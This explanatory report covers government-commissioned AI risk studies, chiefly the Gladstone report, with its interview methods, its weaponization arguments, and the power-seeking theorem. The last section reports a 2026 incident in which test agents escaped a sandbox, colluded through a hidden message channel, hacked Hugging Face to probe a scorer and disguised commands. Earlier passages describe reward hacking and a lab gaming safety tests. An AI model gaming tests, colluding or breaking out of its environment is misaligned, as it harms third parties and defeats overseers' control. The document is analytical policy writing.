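# The Gladstone AI report and other government-commissioned studies of AI risk that reached Congress

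## What government-commissioned studies are and how they reach Congress

Government-commissioned studies of AI risk are reports that Congress or a federal agency orders to learn how dangerous advanced AI might become and how the law should address it. The first appeared in 2019. Appointed commissioners wrote some, and private contractors, agency officials and Congress's research staff wrote the rest.

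Government-sponsored studies have given Congress conflicting advice on AI. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that Congress created in 2018, ended its work in 2021 with a *Final Report* that set out a strategy for "winning the AI era". In March 2024 Gladstone AI, a four-person company working under a State Department contract, published a plan under which Congress would outlaw the largest training runs, the computing jobs that produce the most powerful models. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a standing body that reports to Congress every year, urged lawmakers to fund a crash program to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or beats people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The three studies had different kinds of government sponsorship, and their advice carries different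 degrees of authority.

### Four routes to Congress

Congress created 174 commissions by law between 1989 and 2025, according to *Congressional Commissions* (2026) from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which writes nonpartisan reports for members of Congress and their staff. The count covers only temporary bodies, so it includes the NSCAI but not the USCC, which dates from 2000. Party leaders in the House and Senate usually choose a commission's members, sometimes together with executive officials. Congress and the executive branch both nominated the NSCAI's 15 commissioners. The commissioners are responsible for their commission's conclusions. Mike Kuiken, a USCC commissioner, said in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that the USCC usually holds six hearings a year, each co-chaired by a Republican and a Democrat, and then publishes its recommendations. All 12 commissioners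 voted to approve the USCC's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025).

A commission's recommendations are advisory, and in most cases Congress does not have to respond to them, according to the Congressional Research Service. Exceptions are rare, and Congress must write them into law beforehand. Under the base-closure laws, for instance, a commission's list of military bases to close took effect after the president approved it, unless Congress rejected the whole list. Neither the NSCAI nor the USCC had such power.

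Critics have long complained that legislators set up commissions to get credit for addressing a subject without taking a position on it. The case for commissions is that they can bring in specialists, study one problem for longer than a committee can, and deal with matters that no single committee controls, such as AI. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, called for a new bipartisan commission on AI and cited the inquiries that followed the end of the Cold War and the attacks of September 11, 2001. None of the four commissions that Congress created from 2023 through 2025 has AI in its name.

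A federal agency can also commission a study without a request from Congress. The agency frames the question, then chooses and pays a contractor. GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* reports that the State Department commissioned a study from Gladstone in November 2022. The contractor's authors are responsible for the study's conclusions, and the agency may adopt or ignore their advice. No general rule requires anyone to send the finished study to Congress. Legislators learn of it if the agency passes it on, the authors ask for meetings, or the press covers it.

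Often Congress wants the answer from the agency itself, so it writes a reporting requirement into a law. The requirement normally specifies what the report must contain, which official must submit it, who receives it, when it is due, and whether it is due once or repeatedly. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020) identified more than 3,000 of these requirements in the laws of a single two-year Congress. The official named in the law is responsible for the report's contents, even if staff or hired experts write it. That official has a legal duty to deliver the report, but Congress doesn't have to do anything with it. It is hard to tell whether agencies deliver what they owe, because some deadlines are vague, nobody keeps a complete inventory of what is due, and some reports fall short of what the law asked for. A 2022 law made many reports easier to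 find by requiring agencies to also send the reports it covers to the Government Publishing Office, which posts them online, according to GovInfo's *About Congressionally Mandated Reports*.

An agency must carry out a study required by statute, but a request that appears only in the committee report accompanying a bill is not binding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Are Reporting Requirements Submitted to Congress?*. The agency may still comply to stay on good terms with the committee. Presidents can also order studies by executive order, and a later president can cancel the order. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 gave agencies more than 100 AI-related tasks, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Some of those tasks were studies of dangerous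 uses of AI. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

GAO and CRS are support agencies, offices inside the legislative branch whose career staff write for Congress directly. A law, a committee or a single member can prompt a GAO study. The head of GAO, the Comptroller General, can also start one on his own authority, as happened with the 2025 report. GAO takes institutional responsibility for what it publishes. An agency that receives a GAO recommendation must tell Congress in writing what it has done about it. Commissions and contractors can't count on such a response to their recommendations, but the agency remains free to do very little. In December 2023 GAO made 35 recommendations on AI to 19 agencies, and by July 2025 the agencies had carried out four. Officials can also decline to meet GAO, as two White House offices did for the 2025 report, although one of them sent written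 comments. CRS explains a subject and the options open to Congress without recommending any of them.

These routes overlap. A clause in a defense law created the NSCAI, and CRS uses that clause as an example of a reporting requirement. The USCC publishes staff papers and research by outside contractors alongside its annual report. For example, its *All Announcements* page for September 2026 lists a study of undersea cables by the China Strategic Risks Institute. So a news story about what "a congressional commission" found may be describing a report that 12 commissioners voted on or a study by one contractor.

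### "Commissioned by" and "endorsed by"

"Commissioned by the State Department" means that the department paid for a report, not that it agreed with it. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), the Gladstone report, carries a disclaimer on its cover page that the contents are the authors' responsibility and do not reflect the views of the department or the U.S. government. Such disclaimers are routine. They let an agency hear outside advice without being committed to it, and a contractor who could publish only what the agency already believed would be of little use. Because of the disclaimer, nobody can cite the report as U.S. policy. By the same reasoning, the department's silence about a recommendation is not a rejection of it.

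Sponsorship still shows that some official thought the question worth public money, and the sponsor's wording shaped the work. Endorsement takes a further act, such as an agency writing a recommendation into a rule or Congress passing it into law. Congress endorsed several of the NSCAI's early recommendations in this way while the commission was still at work, by including them in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense law, for fiscal year 2021.

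A commission's vote falls somewhere in between. It commits the commissioners but not the political leaders who appointed them. If the commission is bipartisan, a unanimous vote is evidence that people in both parties can accept the conclusions. A vote shows what the members were willing to sign, but not whether they had good evidence for it.

### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and also the companies that build them. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, was a frontier model in 2023 but no longer is. The USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a plain-English guide for Congress, defines frontier models in much the same way, by top performance on complex tasks such as coding and mathematics. Harris and colleagues define frontier labs as organizations that build cutting-edge general-purpose systems and whose research aims at artificial general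 intelligence or could plausibly lead to it, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats people across nearly all intellectual tasks. A single system that could replace a good lawyer, a good chemist and a good military planner would be a candidate. The studies define AGI differently. In the Gladstone report, Harris and colleagues require a system to outperform humans in every domain that matters economically or strategically, and give the example of making long-term plans that are likely to work in the real world. The USCC's 2024 definition, repeated in its *Two Loops* (2026), covers human capabilities across all cognitive domains. A system that ran companies and planned campaigns better than any human, but wrote poor novels, could count as AGI under the Gladstone definition but not the USCC's.

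Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or comparable irreversible damage, up to human extinction. The usual example is a pandemic from an engineered virus. Harris and colleagues define the term as the risk of "catastrophic events", including extinction, but they give no lower limit, so it is unclear whether an attack that killed a thousand people would qualify.

AI might cause such a catastrophe in two main ways. Weaponization is the deliberate use of AI to cause great harm, as when a terrorist group uses a model to help make a pathogen or break into a power grid's control systems. Loss of control, which requires no malicious person, occurs when an AI system acts against its developers' wishes in ways they cannot stop, for instance by copying itself to outside computers when they try to shut it down. The remedies differ, since protecting a model from thieves does a lot to prevent weaponization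 but much less to prevent loss of control. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, has used a definition of high-risk models that covers both dangers. It includes models that could make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons much easier for non-experts to obtain, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception.

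Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, used to train a model. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or ban applies. Executive Order 14110, for example, required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would take 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 116 days, to reach that figure. Regulators like the measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts. However, it isn't a direct measure of what a model can do, because the abilities a model gains from a given amount of compute change as methods improve.

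Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it, which is why theft is a concern in the studies. "Open weights" means anyone can download them. The USCC gives DeepSeek V4, from China, and OpenAI's gpt-oss as examples. ChatGPT is closed, meaning that OpenAI keeps the weights and people use it through the company's website or software.

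### The main studies by date

- July 2019 to March 2021: the NSCAI issues an initial report, two interim reports and its final report.
- February 2024: Gladstone completes *Defense in Depth* for the State Department. The public release follows on March 11.
- April 2024: the Department of Homeland Security completes an assessment of AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, as Executive Order 14110 required.
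- October 2024: the research organization RAND publishes an assessment of global catastrophic risks, AI among them, which a 2022 law required of the Department of Homeland Security.
- November 19, 2024: the USCC releases the annual report that contains its AGI proposal, one of 32 recommendations by the count of SpaceNews.
- April 2025: the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created in 2021, publishes its final report.
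- September 2025: GAO publishes its survey of federal AI requirements, and a Commerce Department testing center publishes an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.
- November 18, 2026: the USCC releases the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), with a chapter on China's effort to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to model weights.

### How to judge a study

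A study's conclusions depend partly on what its sponsor asked for. The law that created the NSCAI directed it to examine national competitiveness and technological advantage as well as the risks of military use, so a report about winning was likely. Gladstone's stated aim was to counter catastrophic risks from weaponization and loss of control, so a plan for restrictions was also likely. Some of the disagreement between the two reports comes from these different assignments, and more evidence would not remove it.

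Harris and colleagues drew on conversations with more than 200 people in governments, cloud companies, AI safety organizations and the frontier labs. The NSCAI reported hundreds of discussions. Totals like these mean little unless the reader also knows how the people were chosen and whether a given claim can be traced to someone in a position to know.

How these studies are checked varies even more. The NSCAI posted over 700 pages of draft material for public comment, and GAO follows published auditing standards and seeks comments from the agencies it reviews. Harris and colleagues candidly conceded that some of their recommendations might be flawed and asked for experts to vet them, but this leaves the vetting to others. A test of a model can be checked by having another laboratory repeat it to see if the result is the same.

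A study's effect on Congress can be the hardest thing to establish about it. Congress may hold a hearing, introduce a bill, pass a law or do nothing afterwards. A law that resembles a recommendation may not have come from it, because the same ideas circulate among a few hundred people in Washington. The link is easiest to show when a study supplied draft legislative text, as the NSCAI's did, and the wording appears in the statute.

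## How the Gladstone report was commissioned and what its interviews show

Jeremie and Edouard Harris began warning officials about AI in 2021, the year before any agency asked them for a study. The brothers first had doubts about AI in 2019, while running an AI start-up, because of GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI. GPT-3 confirmed those doubts in 2020, because OpenAI had made a far more capable system largely by making it bigger, and could do so again. They told VentureBeat that they checked this reasoning with researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, then left their company and spent twelve months studying AI safety and briefing security leaders in the United States, Canada and Britain. About a year before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, they were teaching courses on the subject to senior U.S. officials. They founded Gladstone with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official,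 in 2021 according to GZERO Media and in 2022 according to VentureBeat.

The brothers recalled in TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* that officials at many of the early briefings agreed the risks were serious but said another office was responsible for them. In late 2021 they reached the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, whose teams deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers across the government. Jeremie Harris and Beall, then Gladstone's chief executive, briefed the bureau. In October 2022 it put out a tender for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors, and Gladstone won the contract. Small specialist firms often get government work this way, but it meant that the bureau had hired people who had already told it the danger was serious, so it was unlikely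 to get a report concluding that AI didn't need monitoring.

The contract was worth $250,000, according to public records cited by TIME. In a passage in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*, Gladstone described the job as an assessment of security risk from "weaponized and misaligned AI". Misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The contract also paid for a 128-page background study, which the company submitted in November 2023. *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2023) described the leading companies, their models and the ways these could cause harm. The 247-page action plan reached the department on February 26, 2024.

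The bureau has not said publicly whether it added AI to its list, and TIME got no answer when it asked. In June 2024 the department told The Washington Times (2024) that Gladstone's work was "just one of many sources" it might consult, that AI experts disagreed about the nature and urgency of the risk, and that it would keep working on the subject with other agencies.

### Who took part

Harris and colleagues worked on the plan for thirteen months. Their contacts at the frontier labs were both "formal and informal", so the total of more than 200 conversations may include casual talks as well as scheduled interviews.

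Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that, in choosing whom to interview, the team already knew who the main contributors to the field were and tried to cover the full range of informed opinion, including skeptics of AI risk. At the labs, they spoke to executives and members of the policy, safety and capabilities teams (capabilities staff work on making models more powerful). Egan's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* lists the labs as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. The team also visited universities in the United States and Britain and met AI auditing firms and civil society groups. In a series of workshops, weapons experts from across the U.S. government looked for faults in the team's analysis and recommendations.

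Social scientists call this purposive sampling, which means choosing interviewees for what they know instead of at random. It is a sensible way to look for problems, since someone checking for a faulty boiler in a factory would learn more from the people who run it than from a random sample of the workforce. But it can't show how common an opinion is, because the results depend on whom the interviewers knew and who agreed to talk.

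The lab employees who described their worries did so anonymously. Jeremie Harris and his colleagues also withheld the labs' names, according to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*. Harris said many of these employees thought they would lose their influence over later decisions if they went public. That is a good reason for secrecy, and some of them would probably not have talked without it. But it leaves readers unable to tell whether several complaints came from several labs or from one, or whether the person complaining worked on the system in question.

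Harris also told TIME that the project had become a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their organizations would avoid a catastrophe. People with such doubts had a reason to seek out Gladstone that their contented colleagues lacked.

### What lab employees told them

Security was the most concrete complaint. Harris and colleagues wrote that many technical staff privately thought their lab could not stop a skilled attacker from stealing its technology over a long campaign. They concluded that attempts to steal models would probably succeed unless the government directly helped the labs, if they had not succeeded already. A few months later, the brothers told The Washington Times about employees working on their laptops at Starbucks and people running experiments on AI models without proper supervision. In another story, a lab's security official saw no sign of Chinese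 theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's own, although a thief might keep a stolen model secret. Edouard Harris heard this indirectly, from an insider who was relaying a conversation between the official and an AI worker. Google DeepMind told the newspaper that it took security seriously, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond.

Other complaints concerned incentives. One employee described a "lax approach to safety" at a lab that did not want to slow down its work. Another said their lab expected AGI fairly soon but lacked the means to contain it. An expert with direct knowledge of one lab thought it was gaming its safety tests, which a developer can do by finding out the questions in advance and training a model to answer them.

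In the 2023 survey, Harris and colleagues described conversations with researchers at large American technology companies. Some of these researchers suggested that worries about public opinion and future regulation influenced which models the companies released and what safety research they published. Some also complained that company lawyers kept researchers from mentioning catastrophic risks in their papers. The survey has no figures for how many people said so. If the complaints were true, published research understated the staff's concerns, which is a strong argument for interviewing them in private.

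The remark that got the most attention came from a person at a well-known lab, who said that openly releasing one particular next-generation model would be "horribly bad" because its powers of persuasion could "break democracy" if someone used them to interfere in elections. Because Harris and colleagues named neither the lab nor the model, outsiders cannot check whether the company ever released it or what happened if it did.

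Gladstone also asked AI experts at the labs to estimate the chance that, during 2024, an AI incident could have "global and irreversible effects". Their estimates ranged from 4% to 20%, according to Egan. Harris and colleagues acknowledged that the estimates were informal and probably subject to significant bias.

### From quotations to percentages

A range of 4% to 20% could describe very different sets of answers. If ten people answered, the average could be as low as 5.6%, with nine saying 4% and one saying 20%, or as high as 18.4%, with one saying 4% and nine saying 20%. Egan doesn't report how many people answered, how the team picked them, or any answers between 4% and 20%.

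The bottom of the range is also odd. Jeremie Harris said the team had consulted skeptics, yet nobody in this group gave a figure below 4% for a single year. Either the skeptics worked elsewhere, the team didn't ask them for a number, or they declined to give one. In each case, the range leaves out the people most likely to lower it.

The phrase "global and irreversible effects" is also ambiguous. It might mean a pandemic that kills millions, but the result of a presidential election also has global effects that nobody can reverse. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz pointed this out in March 2024, and thought that differences in definition could explain much of the spread in the estimates. He would have put the chance near the low end of the range if the phrase meant something like a thousand deaths, and would have thought the numbers absurdly high if it meant human extinction. The word "could" adds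 to the ambiguity, because an incident that could lead to disaster is much more likely than one that does.

Estimates of AI risk can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, but 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of AI, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second figure should have been lower than the first.

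No AI incident in 2024 had catastrophic, global and irreversible effects. This is weak evidence against the experts' estimates, since even someone who put the risk at 20% thought there was an 80% chance that no such incident would happen that year. Showing that the experts were too pessimistic would require asking them the same question every year and seeing several years pass without such an incident.

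The quotations have a similar problem. Mowshowitz noted that Harris and colleagues relied on three people's accounts to support a central claim, that the labs had no adequate defenses against loss of control. A skeptic could reasonably assume these were the three most worried people out of about 200, each describing their greatest worry. If the other 197 thought things were fine, three worried people would not be so bad. Mowshowitz wanted to know what percentage of the people asked thought their lab was unprepared. He already believed, partly from his own sources, that the report's picture was broadly right, but he didn't think the report would convince an informed skeptic.

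He was right to ask, as a hypothetical example shows. If the team interviewed 60 lab employees and quoted six worried ones, the published quotations could be exactly the same whether only those six were worried (10%) or 54 were (90%). The quotations would prove only that at least six of the 60 were worried.

Counting every interviewee's opinion would not be enough either, because worried people may be more willing to talk. For example, labs might have 2,000 employees, of whom 200 are worried. If 20% of the worried employees and 2% of the others agreed to an interview, the interviewers would meet 40 worried people and 36 others. About 53% of interviewees would be worried, compared with 10% of all employees. Interviews could also understate the share of worried staff if those staff were more afraid of losing their jobs.

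The individual accounts may still be accurate. One accurate report that a lab is gaming its tests is enough to show that the practice exists, and a regulator might want to act on it whatever the rest of the staff think. But the interviews don't show how widespread the alarm was in 2023. Neither does the theoretical half of the report's case, which Harris and colleagues conceded had "significant limitations", according to *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024).

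*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interview study that ran from March 2023 to February 2024, lists its questions and the dates of its interviews. It also notes that the questions changed along the way and that the interviewer did not always ask them exactly as printed. Gladstone could have published the same details, along with a count of answers to each question, without naming anyone.

### What lab employees have said since

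By 2026 many lab employees were expressing such worries under their own names. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on July 28, 2026, calls on the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI that automates AI research. The signers see "a real risk" that AI will advance faster than people's capacity to understand or control it. An early version of the page listed 1,171 employees of frontier companies, and Willison gives a later count of 1,324. The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

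The letter is better evidence than the Gladstone quotations in two respects: many of the signers are identifiable, and everyone can read the sentence they agreed to. But that sentence is easy to agree to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said in Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the signers want the option of slowing down later and that many of them do not want a pause. Someone could sign it whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or 50%.

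Signing the letter also took less courage than talking to Gladstone had. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Some people may sign a petition because their bosses support it.

The share of employees who signed is hard to work out, even with an exact count of names. Axios reported in *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had nearly 200,000 employees and OpenAI fewer than 10,000. The 1,324 signatures equal about 0.6% of those two workforces combined, but most of Alphabet's staff don't work on frontier AI. If the relevant group were 10,000 researchers and engineers across all the labs, the share would be about 13%. People who didn't sign may have disagreed, been too busy, or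 never seen the letter.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, Nolan reports. Jeremie Harris had likewise told TIME in 2024 that the people who tracked the risks most closely were often the most worried. Coxon, however, said that staff at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which suggests that alarm is far from universal and varies between companies.

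Hubinger's 10% figure covers ten years, while Gladstone's 4% to 20% range covers one, so the figure doesn't confirm the range. If the risk is constant, a 10% chance over a decade is about 1% a year, whereas a 4% chance every year adds up to about 34% over a decade, and a 20% chance to about 89%. Hubinger was also talking about extinction, a much worse outcome than most readings of "global and irreversible effects", so the two sets of numbers don't contradict each other. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a figure like 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a lab, so it need not come from a calculation.

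A later incident gives some support to the anonymous employee's worry about containment. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. According to Nolan, Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

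## The Gladstone report's case that AI could be weaponized or escape control

No AI system had caused a catastrophe when Gladstone wrote its plan, so interviews about conditions at the labs could not show that one was likely. Harris and colleagues' argument that one was likely runs roughly as follows. The frontier labs are trying to build AGI, and competition rewards them for speed more than for safety. Thieves will steal some of their models or companies will release them openly, and dangerous people will get them and use them as weapons. A sufficiently capable system may also resist being turned off, even if everyone in charge of it means well.

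A reader who dismisses the idea of AI escaping human control as science fiction can still worry about stolen models and cyberattacks.

### The race and the spread of models

The labs' ambitions are the best documented part of the report's case. By early 2024, all of them had publicly said they intended or expected to reach AGI by the end of the decade. According to Egan, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Nvidia had said it could come by 2028. Others expected AGI much later, and the Gladstone team conceded that regulation could "prove harmful" if progress was slow.

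In the 2023 survey, Harris and colleagues added that nobody can predict what the next model will be able to do. The computing power used for the leading models was growing more than fourfold a year, and new abilities kept surprising the developers. For example, users found that GPT-4 could split a complex job into parts and assign them to copies of itself, which its predecessor could not do. A lab trying to build a powerful but safe model might therefore build one that is too powerful to be safe.

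A worried lab could stop, but its rivals might carry on without it. Each lab also wants to reach AGI first so that it can apply its own safety methods, which gives even a cautious lab a reason to hurry. This account of the incentives is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Harris and colleagues cite a single trade-press article to support the claim that labs paid less attention to safety as they raced. One of their own examples points the other way, since safety researchers developed the technique of training models on human ratings of their answers, which became a key part of ChatGPT's success. So competition discourages only the safety work that takes time or money without improving the product, such as protecting model weights from foreign spies.

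Altering an existing model is cheap. In March 2023 someone leaked LLaMA, a model that Meta had given only to selected researchers. For about $600, developers then trained a version that came close to an early ChatGPT model on several tasks. Users can easily remove the safety training from an open model, and can even do it by accident with less than a dollar's worth of computing. Open models trailed proprietary ones by as little as nine months in training compute. Edouard Harris told VentureBeat that open models benefit safety research, but that the risks outweigh the benefits as models become more powerful. He said "you can't take it back" if someone turns a released model into a weapon.

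The claim that release is irreversible is hard to dispute, but how much that matters depends on what the model can do. A nine-month lag also gives defenders nine months to use the better model.

### Weaponization

A model can become useful as a weapon without anyone intending it. GPT-4 learned to write software, and malware is software. An attacker can also take a general model and retrain it for the purpose. Harris and colleagues listed the forms of weaponization they thought most likely and most harmful, and warned that any such list would be incomplete:

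- cyberattacks that cripple critical infrastructure
- disinformation campaigns tailored to individuals, or aimed at companies and markets
- robotic weapons such as drone swarms
- psychological manipulation and impersonation, including of people in a military chain of command
- biological and chemical weapons, and new materials with military uses
- manufacturing methods that get around export controls on sensitive technology

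Criminals were already using cloned voices in scams in 2023, but an AI that could crash the North American power grid on a typed command was an extrapolation. Harris and colleagues acknowledged that weaponized AI had not yet had catastrophic effects, which they attributed to the limits of existing systems. Their argument that AI could go from aiding scams to causing mass death therefore depends on models continuing to improve as they get larger.

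The report also assumes that better AI would remove the main obstacle attackers face. But a group planning a biological attack needs materials, laboratory skills and a way to avoid arrest. Federal agencies later obtained separate assessments of how much difference AI makes. In cybersecurity, defenders have AI too. The Gladstone team called the balance between attack and defense unclear, but thought attackers might well have the advantage because there are so many targets.

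Researchers at the labs had voiced concern that AI systems built in the next 12 to 36 months might be able to carry out catastrophic malware attacks, help design biological weapons and direct swarms of autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves). In the survey, Harris and colleagues thought it "very likely" that AI would show at least some of these abilities within three years, or by November 2026.

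### Why a system might resist being turned off

Developers can't write down everything they want from a model, so they train it to do well on something they can measure. OpenAI once trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding a high score. The program learned to circle in the wrong direction and smash into walls, because this earned more points than finishing the race. The outer alignment problem is the problem of finding a measure that a model can safely pursue single-mindedly.

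A program trained on a good measure may still not learn the intended goal. Researchers trained another program to reach a coin that always lay in the same part of a game's map. When they moved the coin, the program still went to the old location. Getting a system to adopt the goal it was trained on is called the inner alignment problem. Harris and colleagues considered both problems unsolved.

The Gladstone report argued that a capable system with an unintended goal would be dangerous because the same intermediate steps help with almost any goal. A system has reason to avoid shutdown because it can't finish its task once someone turns it off. It has reason to gather money and computers because it can do more with them, and to protect its goal because it will stop pursuing that goal if someone rewrites it. The report called these behaviors power-seeking. A system doesn't need consciousness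 or a human desire to dominate to behave this way.

Harris and colleagues gave the example of an AI that manages the power grid and must minimize the gap between supply and demand. It calculates that the gap would be smallest if demand were zero, so it plans a blackout. They admitted that the story was simplified and that a realistic version would need expertise in grid security.

### The power-seeking theorem

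The theoretical support comes from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, a paper that Alexander Turner and four colleagues first posted in 2019. Harris and colleagues cited it in the first sentence of their action plan to support the claim that AI is creating risks like those of weapons of mass destruction.

The paper is about idealized decision-makers. Its environments consist of states and actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns more reward over time. Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, optimal policies for most reward functions steer toward states that keep more options open.

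To see why in a simple case, suppose a system must press one of two buttons. "Off" leads only to shutdown, while "on" lets the system choose any one of *n* other outcomes. Each of the *n* + 1 outcomes gets a reward drawn at random from the same continuous range, so there are no ties. "Off" is better only if shutdown has the highest reward. Every outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so "off" is better with probability 1/(*n* + 1) and "on" with probability *n*/(*n* + 1).

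When *n* is 2, there are six equally likely rankings of the three outcomes. Shutdown ranks first in two of them, so "on" is better in the other four, or 2/3 of cases. When *n* is 9, "on" is better in 90% of cases, and when *n* is 99, it is better in 99%. Another way to see this is to take any set of rewards that favors shutdown and swap shutdown's reward with that of one of the other outcomes, which makes "on" better. There are *n* possible swaps, so every case that favors "off" has *n* counterparts that favor "on". Turner and colleagues used this kind of argument for much larger environments.

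The theorem counts reward functions, but developers don't choose rewards at random. Suppose the rewards in the toy case are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the designer adds 0.5 to the reward for shutdown. With *n* = 2, "on" is then better in only about 21% of cases instead of 67%. If the designer adds 1, "on" is never better. The theorem doesn't address whether developers can reliably give a real model a preference for shutdown, which is the alignment problem.

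A trained model is also not an optimal policy. Training reinforces behavior that earned reward on past examples, which may produce a collection of habits instead of a planner that compares every possible future. The program that ran to the coin's old location, for example, wasn't maximizing its reward. Choosing "on" also has no downside in the toy case, whereas a real system that fought its operators might lose.

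Turner has since complained in online comments that people wrongly cite his results as if they covered actual trained systems. Harris and colleagues did something close to this when they wrote that theoretical work had shown that early signs of power-seeking were "likely to generalize to any sufficiently capable and context-aware systems" unless researchers solved the open problems in alignment. They cited a 2022 forum post that Edouard Harris had co-written for experiments in which simple agents sought to keep their options open.

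The theorem still supports the weaker claim that if a system plans far ahead and nobody knows its goal, its operators shouldn't assume it will be indifferent to being turned off.

### LeCun, Ng and the replies

Yann LeCun, then Meta's head of AI, argued that a machine would have no reason to resist shutdown once it had achieved its goal. Harris and colleagues replied that many goals have no end point. Even a system with a limited goal might keep acting to raise the probability that it had succeeded. For example, a delivery robot might keep checking a parcel forever.

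LeCun also said that only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. The Gladstone team answered that labs already train models on open-ended measures, since a model can always get better at predicting the next word, and that the labs can't tell beforehand how capable a model will be. But the team also says that training doesn't reliably instill the intended goal, so a model trained on an open-ended measure may or may not have an open-ended goal.

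LeCun also argued that a specialized machine built to stop a rogue one would always win if it had similar computing power. Harris and colleagues doubted that anyone could build a trustworthy defender. They also expected the first AGI to have far more training compute than its nearest rival, and a head start of weeks or months. The disagreement comes down to whether one system will get far ahead of the others. If several labs stay close together, it is easier to give a defender similar computing power.

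Andrew Ng, who once led the Google Brain research group, accused large technology companies of stoking fear of extinction to burden their open-source competitors. The Gladstone team agreed that the companies have an incentive to do this. But they pointed out that Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning (the method behind today's models), left Google to speak freely about the risks, and that the warnings could lead a government to nationalize the labs. A warning can also be true even if the company giving it stands to benefit.

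Some readers complained that Gladstone countered experts' opinions by citing other experts, and the complaint is partly fair. Harris and colleagues mentioned repeatedly that two of the three founders of deep learning, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had come to see AI as a catastrophic risk. The third, LeCun, disagrees, and a two-to-one split among eminent scientists is weak evidence of how a machine will behave. The rest of the survey does give arguments, but in 2023 neither side had much evidence from the behavior of real AI systems.

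### The 2026 break-ins

That changed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), traced it to a hacking test. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code. The test's designers estimated that 30% to 40% of the programs were impossible to break into that way.

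OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but some of those with impossible tasks found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They had worked out within hours how to calculate the hidden codes without breaking into anything, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them for cheating. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers, as was first reported.

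The incident strongly supports the argument about imperfect measures. Like the boat in the racing game, the agents pursued a passing score in ways their developers did not want, despite instructions to use only the specified flaw. The incident also supports the claim that resources and access are useful for many goals. Nobody asked the agents to obtain internet access, passwords or administrator rights, but they acquired all three because these helped them cheat. Their written reasoning showed that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they joined in. This fits what Harris and colleagues wrote in the Gladstone survey, that getting a system to understand a goal is probably easier than getting it to pursue that goal. About 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained small-scale tests in which an agent had disguised the command it was running.

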